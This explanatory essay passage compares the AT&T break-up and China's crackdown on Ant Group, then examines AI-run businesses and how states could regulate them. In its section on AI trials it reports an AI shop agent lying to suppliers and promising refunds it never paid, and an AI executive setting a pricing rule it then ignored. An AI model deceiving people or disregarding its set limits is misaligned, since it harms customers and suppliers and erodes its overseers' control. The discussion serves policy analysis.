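In February Caspar Weinberger, the new defence secretary, wrote to the attorney general that the Pentagon's control of its strategic weapons depended on AT&T's network. He later told the Senate that he had urged the Justice Department to dismiss the suit. In April his deputy repeated the request to Baxter by telephone and letter. Baxter told reporters the next day that he did not intend "to fold up my tent and go away". Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM* also quoted his vow to "litigate it to the eyeballs". The day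 after the press conference, he said that any break-up order would take the military's concerns into account.

The Pentagon then gave its reasons in a study dated 30 June 1981, arguing that separate companies would have no incentive to plan a network together and that a break-up would have a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on that network. AT&T's lawyers offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing to find out who had written it.

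Greene (1981) found in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* that the Pentagon had written the study but relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. No one had checked AT&T's information in any substantial way. AT&T was the only private company to comment on the draft, and officials consulted nobody in the industry who favoured a break-up. The general counsel of the Defense Communications Agency testified that no federal agency had become knowledgeable about the network before this study. The Pentagon therefore had to ask AT&T how much harm breaking up the company would do.

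Greene criticised the officials for helping the government's opponent in a lawsuit, but he admitted the study as evidence. He reasoned that the Pentagon had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave the study less weight than he would have given an independent one.

### What protected the prosecutors

Baxter's position was weaker than it looked, because President Reagan could lawfully have ordered him to drop the suit and had criticised it during his campaign. A cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended dismissing the suit. Kauper believes almost the whole cabinet agreed, and probably Reagan too.

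The case survived for several reasons. The attorney general, William French Smith, and his deputy both had past connections with AT&T, so they had to stay out of it, leaving Baxter solely responsible. Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dismissed it otherwise. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, feared the political damage if the president ordered a dismissal less than ten years after Watergate. Then, on 11 September 1981, Greene refused to throw out the government's case, writing that its evidence showed that the Bell System "had violated the antitrust laws", so nobody could now claim that the suit was hopeless.

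AT&T and the Defense Department had prevailed with the same argument in the earlier suit, which ended in 1956, and the military's dependence on AT&T does not seem to have lessened between the two suits. But in the 1950s the attorney general himself wanted to end the suit, no judge had heard the evidence, and the court approved the settlement after a brief hearing. In 1974 Congress passed the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. Two suits are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the outcomes differed because of the legal institutions and the people in office. Some of that was luck, since a different attorney general might have had no connection with AT&T.

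### How the settlement dealt with the military's concern

On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, about three-quarters of its assets. It kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance network, and gained the right to enter the computer business. Kauper believes Greene's ruling had convinced AT&T it would lose the case. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* gives another motive, that Congress was working on legislation that might have treated AT&T more harshly.

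AT&T lost the local lines it had used to block competitors. Some observers still thought the deal favored the company, since it kept its most promising businesses.

The settlement published by the U.S. Department of Justice required the local companies to provide "a single point of contact" for national security and emergencies. It also allowed them to share a central engineering organisation and required AT&T to support them until September 1987. The Pentagon objected that the contact point had no guaranteed resources or clear authority. The Justice Department addressed the military's concerns in about a third of a page of its 142-page response to public comments.

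Greene took them more seriously. He called the questions about the contact point's resources, funding and authority legitimate, and said he would revisit them when he reviewed AT&T's plan for the break-up. AT&T's chairman also promised Weinberger that the company would meet the military's needs. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional groups. They jointly owned a new research company, Bellcore, which acted as the contact point.

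The military's communications did not collapse after the break-up. The Pentagon may still have been right, because it had wanted a network that could survive a nuclear war, and no such war has tested the divided one. Kauper, the official who filed the suit and so not a neutral judge, thinks the break-up contributed to the lower long-distance prices and faster technical change that followed.

The break-up was possible partly because it changed who owned the network without shutting it down. The same engineers maintained the same cables before and after. A network failure would have done the Pentagon great harm, but AT&T separated the local companies by giving its own shareholders the shares in them, and a carefully planned transfer of that kind was unlikely to cause a failure. AT&T drew up the plan itself, so the people who understood the network best decided how to divide it.

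### China's action against Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group grew out of Alibaba's payment business, and Alibaba owns a third of Ant. Alipay had 711 million monthly users by mid-2020, and Ant reported payments of 118 trillion yuan in mainland China in the year to June, according to Gulf News' *Is Jack Ma back?* (2026). That was more than China's GDP, which is possible because the same money can change hands many times a year.

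Ant also arranged loans through the app and collected fees on them. Banks and other partners supplied about 98 percent of the money, according to its listing documents. If borrowers stopped paying, the banks would bear most of the loss. Regulators had good reason to worry about this, as American supervisors should have worried about the mortgages that Washington Mutual sold to others.

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who controlled Ant, told bankers and officials in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulation was holding back innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had been funding about 2 percent. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing,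 and Ant called off the Hong Kong half. The two listings had been expected to raise about $37 billion, more than any company had raised by going public before.

Officials had probably started writing the lending rules before the speech, since they published them only nine days after it, so they must already have been worried about Ant's loans. But the timing suggests the speech made them act when they did. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping made the decision himself.

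In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.75 billion, for abusing its dominance over merchants. That month financial regulators also told Ant to become a financial holding company, with capital requirements more like a bank's. In January 2023 Ant changed its voting arrangements, cutting Ma's share of the votes from more than half to about 6.2 percent. That July the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, roughly $1 billion, for violating rules on consumer protection, payments and other matters.

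### What it cost

The fines cost the companies much less than the fall in their value. Ant's offer price in 2020 implied a value of $315 billion, and a share buyback in July 2023 valued it at about $78.5 billion. That fall of about $236 billion was more than 200 times the fine on Ant. The Business Times' *Jack Ma-backed Ant's profit fell 79% on AI, health care costs* (2026) uses a lower starting value of $280 billion, which still gives a fall of more than 70 percent. Neither comparison is exact, because Ant set the buyback price itself and it had not been tested by market trading. Alibaba's shares traded above $300 in New York in October 2020 and below $70 two years later.

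China's lockdowns, its property slump, higher interest rates abroad and new competitors also hurt these companies, so the crackdown caused only part of the losses.

The harm to investment is even harder to measure, because officials were acting against other companies at the same time. In July 2021 they removed the app of Didi, a ride-hailing company, from China's app stores days after it sold shares in New York. The same month the government banned companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, which quickly ruined a large industry. After that, investors could not judge the risk of a Chinese company by reading the law, and had good reason to demand a higher return or stay away. Foreign venture capital in China fell sharply over the next few years, but American restrictions and slower growth also discouraged it.

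### Whether China softened because it needed the companies

In February 2025 Xi met business leaders, including Ma, and pledged to protect the rights of private companies. Ma has since become more visible. In June 2026 he planted rice with Alibaba's chief executive, and two months later he reportedly bought about $76 million of Alibaba shares while the company was raising some $10 billion for data centres and other computing equipment.

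Dependence probably explains part of this change. China's economy had slowed, and urban youth unemployment was above 20% in June 2023. The United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which made Chinese AI companies more valuable to the state, and Alibaba is one of the few that can pay for large models and the data centres to run them. Officials may also have learned from the crackdown how much they needed private investors' confidence.

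But by then the state had achieved much of what it wanted, and it gave up little of that afterward. Ma's share of Ant's votes had already fallen to about 6.2 percent. Regulators had restricted Ant's lending, and its main business in China remained unlisted. CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* (2026) describes plans to list only Ant International, Ant's overseas affiliate, in Hong Kong. In June 2026 the market regulator accused several large platforms of misleading advertising, and shares in Alibaba and its competitor JD.com fell sharply, according to *Alibaba stürzt ab* (2026). But a public rebuke is much milder than a fine of 18 billion yuan, so it does not show that regulators would still be as strict as they were in 2021.

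Most likely, China came to depend more on its technology industry but not on Ma or Ant. The state could replace most of what Ant did. Tencent's WeChat Pay competes with Alipay across the country, and the banks that supplied the money for Ant's loans could lend it themselves. A state that treats an industry more gently because it needs jobs and AI models can still punish any one company in it.

### An antitrust suit and a political command

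The two states used very different means, although each left the service running.

| | Bell System | Ant Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Federal prosecutors, before a judge | Regulators and a stock exchange, under the Communist Party's direction |
| Time taken | Just over nine years from the suit to the break-up | Ten days from the speech to the halted listing, and under three years to the fine |
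| How the company could respond | It called about 250 witnesses and negotiated the terms | It could do little but comply |
| What the company lost | Its local telephone companies | Its listing, part of its lending and its founder's control |

Speed is an advantage. If Ant's loans were dangerous, a nine-year court case would have ended too late, and investors would have bought shares shortly before the new lending rules changed their value. AT&T kept its local monopoly throughout its trial.

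The drawback of China's method is that no law limits the government's power to use it. A government that can stop a share sale in a day because it is risky can also stop one because the founder criticised officials, and outsiders can't tell which has happened. Ma made no public appearance for nearly three months after the speech. No judge examined the regulators' reasons as Greene examined the Pentagon's study, or as an American court later examined the blacklisting of Anthropic and found retaliation. Investors lost confidence partly because a company cannot protect itself by obeying rules that officials may change without warning.

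A state that restrains firms by one leader's command may also be easier to capture, because a firm has to win over only that leader. In 1981 AT&T had most of the cabinet on its side and still lost, because a prosecutor and a judge could hold out against the cabinet. China's leadership turned against Ant, but it could have used the same power to protect Ant from its regulators, and the courts would probably not have stopped it.

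The American method did not guarantee independence either, because a president less worried about political damage than Reagan's advisers were could have ended the AT&T case before Greene ruled.

### What neither company could threaten

Dependence does not always stop enforcement, since both states acted against companies they relied on. But neither company could do much to harm the state in return.

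AT&T could not move its cables to another country, and it could not credibly threaten to stop service. A shutdown would have ruined the company and required thousands of employees to cut off the country they lived in. The government could also have taken over the network, as it did for a year from 1918, during and after the First World War. AT&T's executives lobbied and went to court, and when they expected to lose, they settled.

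Ant was in an even weaker position, because its customers, staff and founder were mostly in China, where the state controlled the police, the banks and the courts. If Ant had stopped payments in protest, officials could have put new managers in charge, and many customers could have switched to WeChat Pay within days.

Neither case shows how a state would respond to a company that could use force against it or carry out a threat to stop supplying it. Musk came closest to the second in recent years when he briefly threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft.

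## What would differ if AI ran the firm

AT&T and Ant had executives whom a government could summon and employees who lived under its laws, but an AI-run firm might have neither. Small trials since 2025 give some idea of how such a firm would behave, although a company run by people backed each one.

### Trials of AI-run businesses

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that Claude had made too many mistakes to run it successfully. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in.

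A second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, let the AI see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and got the AI out of bad deals.

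One of those deals would have been illegal under a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. An employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both the shopkeeping AI and a second AI acting as its chief executive were ready to agree before a human colleague told them about the law. The shopkeeping AI also offered someone work as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped each plan once somebody explained the problem, so it seems to have been unaware of the law rather than determined to break it.

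In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a bank card and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. After five months about $60,000 was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales had brought in about $20,000, so about $60,000 had gone out. The AI model had cost about $20,000, and five months' rent came to $37,500 at the $7,500 a month given in News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). That leaves about $2,500, far too little for stock and three people's wages. Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs separately, so the real loss was larger than the $40,000 missing from the budget.

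Luna, an AI store manager, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna did not recommend dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People reviewed and carried out the decision. They had also stepped in several times because Luna overlooked labour law. One employee, quoted in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, said that an AI boss with no humans around wouldn't work.

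Andon Labs' claims need some care because the company benefits from the attention, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for its shop except marketing. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI at running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. Three months later the company offered other people the software behind its businesses, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported that all the businesses on it, including vending machines, were still losing money.

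The best results so far come from Skyfall AI, a start-up founded by two former AI managers at Microsoft. In July 2026 it planned to buy a company, make an AI the chief executive and double the company's revenue in six months while gradually reducing human involvement (Belfiore, 2026, *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société*). By November its AI was running three acquired businesses. Monthly revenue had risen 127.7 percent at one, but at another it was still 3 percent below its level at purchase (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Revenue is a weak measure, because a new owner can raise it by spending heavily on advertising.

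Some start-ups now have a founder and no employees. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes one with a drug in animal testing, where AI agents chose the disease and designed the trial. At another, an agent is managing the construction of a laboratory on a budget of roughly $500,000.

All of these businesses still needed people, none was big enough to matter to a state, and none tried to influence a law. But dealing with officials is mostly paperwork, which may suit AI better than running a shop. The AI manager of a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah. Willison (2026) noted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the same manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

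### Whether a company can lawfully have nobody in charge

In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every corporate director must be a natural person. The rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that these rules already allow a company with no human in charge. A person would set up an LLC, sign an operating agreement requiring it to do whatever a certain piece of software decides, and then resign as its only member.

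Under the model law that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, then leave both.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that it would do best in crime, where having nobody to punish helps most. He doubted that governments could stop it, since they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration to a more tolerant place. In March 2025 the US Treasury made it harder to know who controls American companies by dropping a new requirement that they report their real owners.

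Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would be unlikely to read the LLC statutes as Bayern does, because legislators never meant to create companies without people. That seems right as a prediction about judges, who can usually find a way to avoid a result nobody intended. Such a company would also face practical obstacles, because American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its account, and the IRS requires the name of an individual before it issues a tax number. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, but these hardly affect Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC and the software only runs it.

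The dispute may matter less than it appears, because an owner who signs whatever the AI recommends satisfies all of these rules while the AI still runs the firm. Lawmakers can require a named human far more easily than they can require that the human make the decisions.

### Cheap lobbying and no fear of prison

Cheap lobbying and legal work would help an AI-run firm's opponents as well as the firm. Stigler thought that hardly anyone would study oil policy when only $25 a year was at stake, but an AI assistant might do it for 50 cents. Most people still wouldn't bother to act, since one letter among millions changes almost nothing. Campaign groups would gain more, because their members have already agreed to act together. So cheap AI labour helps an AI-run firm most on issues that no organised group follows, though it wouldn't buy the kind of access Jensen Huang has to Trump.

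An AI system does not fear prison, but this may change little for the largest companies, since prosecutors charged no individual in the HSBC settlement. Proving a crime is a more serious difficulty. American law usually makes a company guilty through the acts and intentions of the people who work for it, so prosecutors may be unable to prove fraud if nobody at the firm meant to deceive a regulator. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis proposed solving this by treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. Many civil penalties do not require intent, and neither did the law that the appeals court applied to Anthropic. Owners who deliberately set an AI to break the law can still go to prison if investigators can prove it.

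### No dissenters, but better records

An AI-run firm has no employees to object to its decisions, as OpenAI's employees did to a political donation, and more AI systems may not fill that role. In Anthropic's shop, an AI chief executive was supposed to stop the AI shopkeeper from being too generous. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic explained that the two shared weaknesses because they ran on the same model. That is probably also why neither noticed the onion law. A firm that appointed a copy of its AI manager as compliance officer would get little independent judgement.

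But an AI-run firm writes down much more than a firm run by people does. Andon Labs could reconstruct from the logs how Luna had forgotten its policy and what it had told the late employee each time. An inspector with a right to the complete logs might find the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. This would work only if the law required the firm to keep the logs and the AI's written reasoning actually drove its decisions, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

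A firm without staff also couldn't offer officials ordinary staff jobs when they leave government. The evidence on the revolving door is mixed, so this probably removes only a small risk. Some of that risk would remain because the owners could still hire whom they like. The firm would also need a lawyer to sign its court filings and a person to meet the bank's requirements, and a former official could do either job for good pay and little work.

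### What the state can cut off

*On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, lists what the agent controls, including a bank account, email and a phone system. The shop also depends on a lease and on a model that Andon Labs pays Anthropic to use. A state could cut off any of these by ordering the provider to act, and the provider would have strong reasons to obey. It can tell a bank to freeze the account, a registrar to dissolve the firm or a model supplier to stop serving it. In June 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's newest models with a single order. A firm can protect itself by running an openly available model on its own computers, or by registering abroad as LoPucki described.

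The state can easily cut off a firm, but doing so makes the loss of the firm's services certain, so p becomes 1 in the enforcement condition. Officials then act only if H is greater than E + L. With H at 10 and E at 1, L must be below 9. In the earlier examples, even a firm that the state could replace fairly easily had an L of 100. Cutting off a firm is therefore useful against small firms or for a short time, but nearly useless against a firm that a country can't do without.

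A court could intervene more gently in an AI-run firm than in a human-run one. When the American government broke up the Bell System, the new companies needed the old engineers. If software runs a firm, a court could leave the computers and contracts in place and change the instructions, or install a different model, so that customers noticed little. This would lower L, perhaps by a lot, provided that the state can access the system and somebody understands the business well enough to write the new instructions. Regulators could prepare by requiring large AI-run firms to keep a plan for this, as large banks must keep living wills.

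### AI that obeys the law

One response to this worry is to require firms to use AI that won't break the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse illegal instructions from the people they work for, especially when they work for governments. They fear "AI henchmen" that are completely loyal and have no conscience or fear of punishment. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and developers would build in obedience to the law in advance, because the threat of prison can't deter software.

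Law-following AI would prevent some of what companies and their allies have done to regulators. It would not have copied people's names onto millions of comments in 2017, or burgled the IRS. But most influence on regulators has been legal. Washington Mutual broke no law by lobbying for looser guidance, nor did UBS by talking of leaving Switzerland or Leading the Future by running attack ads. A law-abiding firm could spend money on changing the law and then obey the new law. It could also become indispensable to the state without doing anything wrong.

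Unclear law causes a further problem. OTS told Washington Mutual that the 2006 mortgage guidance mostly used the word "should". An AI that obeyed only what a court would certainly enforce could have ignored the guidance, while one that obeyed every official statement would have given up the right to challenge a bad rule. O'Keefe and colleagues' idea needs a standard between these two, and companies will lobby whoever writes it.

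Competition makes the requirement both necessary and hard to keep. If a firm saves 8 by breaking a rule and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed 80 to deter it. But a firm that owns only 30 can't lose more than that, so it risks an average loss of 3 to gain 8, however large the official fine is. Honest competitors would lose customers to it. Limited liability causes the same problem in firms run by people, but their managers may still fear disgrace or prison.

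There is some evidence that an AI earns less if it has scruples. In an earlier vending simulation, Andon Labs' AI lied to suppliers about competitors' prices and promised customers refunds it never paid, according to Daily Sabah. Petersson has said that more ruthless models earned more in tests, etailment reported. A simulation probably overstates the profits from ruthlessness, because simulated customers don't sue or warn their friends. Real banks, insurers and licensing bodies might well prefer to deal with a firm whose AI reliably obeyed the law.

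If every firm in a market had to use such AI, honest firms would not be at a disadvantage to local rivals. Checking a few model developers is also easier than checking every business that uses their models. Openly available models are the weak point, since an owner can retrain one to ignore the requirement. The requirement also may not apply to firms abroad.

### Firms with limited aims

The other reply is that a firm needn't want endless growth, and has little reason to fight its regulator once it has earned what its owners asked for. Suppose a firm earns 50 a year under a rule and would earn 80 without it. It could get rid of the rule by spending 10 on lobbying, which would leave 70, but it wouldn't need the extra 20 if its owners had asked for only 50.

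| What the firm aims for | Does it fight the rule? |
|---|---|
| As much profit as possible | Yes, because 70 is more than 50 |
| A profit of at least 40 | No, because it already has 50 |
| A profit of at least 60 | Yes, because only fighting gets it there |
| The best possible chance of earning at least 40 | Yes, if the rule makes a bad year even slightly more likely |

Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with a limited goal may still use unlimited means to make sure it has reached that goal. The limit therefore has to cover how much the firm may spend and do, as well as its goal.

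A cap on profits is no substitute for this. Regulators controlled AT&T's prices for decades, and it still fought hard to keep its monopoly. Current AI systems also don't reliably keep to the limits people give them. The AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop announced that nothing would sell at a margin below 50 percent while it approved hundreds of exceptions.

Even if the limits held, competition would favour firms without them. For example, two firms might start at equal size. The limited one pays most of its profit to its owners and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other reinvests and grows by 15 percent. After 20 years the first would be 2.7 times its original size and the second 16.4 times, so the limited firm would have about 14 percent of their combined business. Regulators would then deal mostly with the kind of firm the limits were meant to prevent.

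That calculation is exaggerated, because no market lets a firm grow by 15 percent forever, and family businesses, cooperatives and charities survive alongside companies that maximise profit. But these organisations rarely determine how the rest of their industry operates. Limiting a firm's aims would help most as a licence condition in fields such as water supply or payments, where the state already decides who may operate and a faster-growing rival can't enter without permission.

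### What regulators have of their own

Both replies need officials who can tell whether an AI obeys the law or keeps to its limits, but the public bodies that test advanced AI are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best equipped, began in 2023 with £100 million and has more than a hundred technical staff. It isn't a regulator, and it tests companies' models by agreement. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information about general-purpose models and, from August 2026, fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

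Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent more than that on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export-control bureau can require companies to report AI incidents, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026). In 2025, the government told CAISI to concentrate on standards and innovation.

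Outside testers, including government institutes, often get less access to a model than the company's own teams, and Mehta suggests weighting their hours by level of access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count as 1, an hour with the ability to retrain it as 0.7, and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. By these weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, 1,000 hours of testing through the public interface count as 200 hours with full access. A company that controls access can therefore weaken an outside test by limiting what the testers can use, without refusing the test.

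Agencies also buy their AI from the companies they may have to investigate. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of its models for $1. The Food and Drug Administration's assistant, Elsa, reportedly runs on Claude, and employees told CNN that it had cited studies that didn't exist. The $1 price is a good deal for taxpayers, but it also gets staff used to one supplier's product before their agency has to pay full price.

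Dependence on the AI industry is harder to avoid than dependence on one company. An agency that drops one supplier, as Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, will probably turn to another company with much the same interest in how the government regulates AI. Agencies could run openly available models on their own computers, which would keep their questions private and their tools working during a dispute. But they would need engineers, and AI companies pay engineers much better than agencies do.

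Anthropic's shop shows why the choice of model also matters. If a firm and its regulator use the same model, the regulator's AI may find nothing wrong with a contract for the same reason that the firm's AI proposed it. An agency that inspects AI-run firms would do better to use a model from a different developer and to keep some people who know about laws like the onion law.
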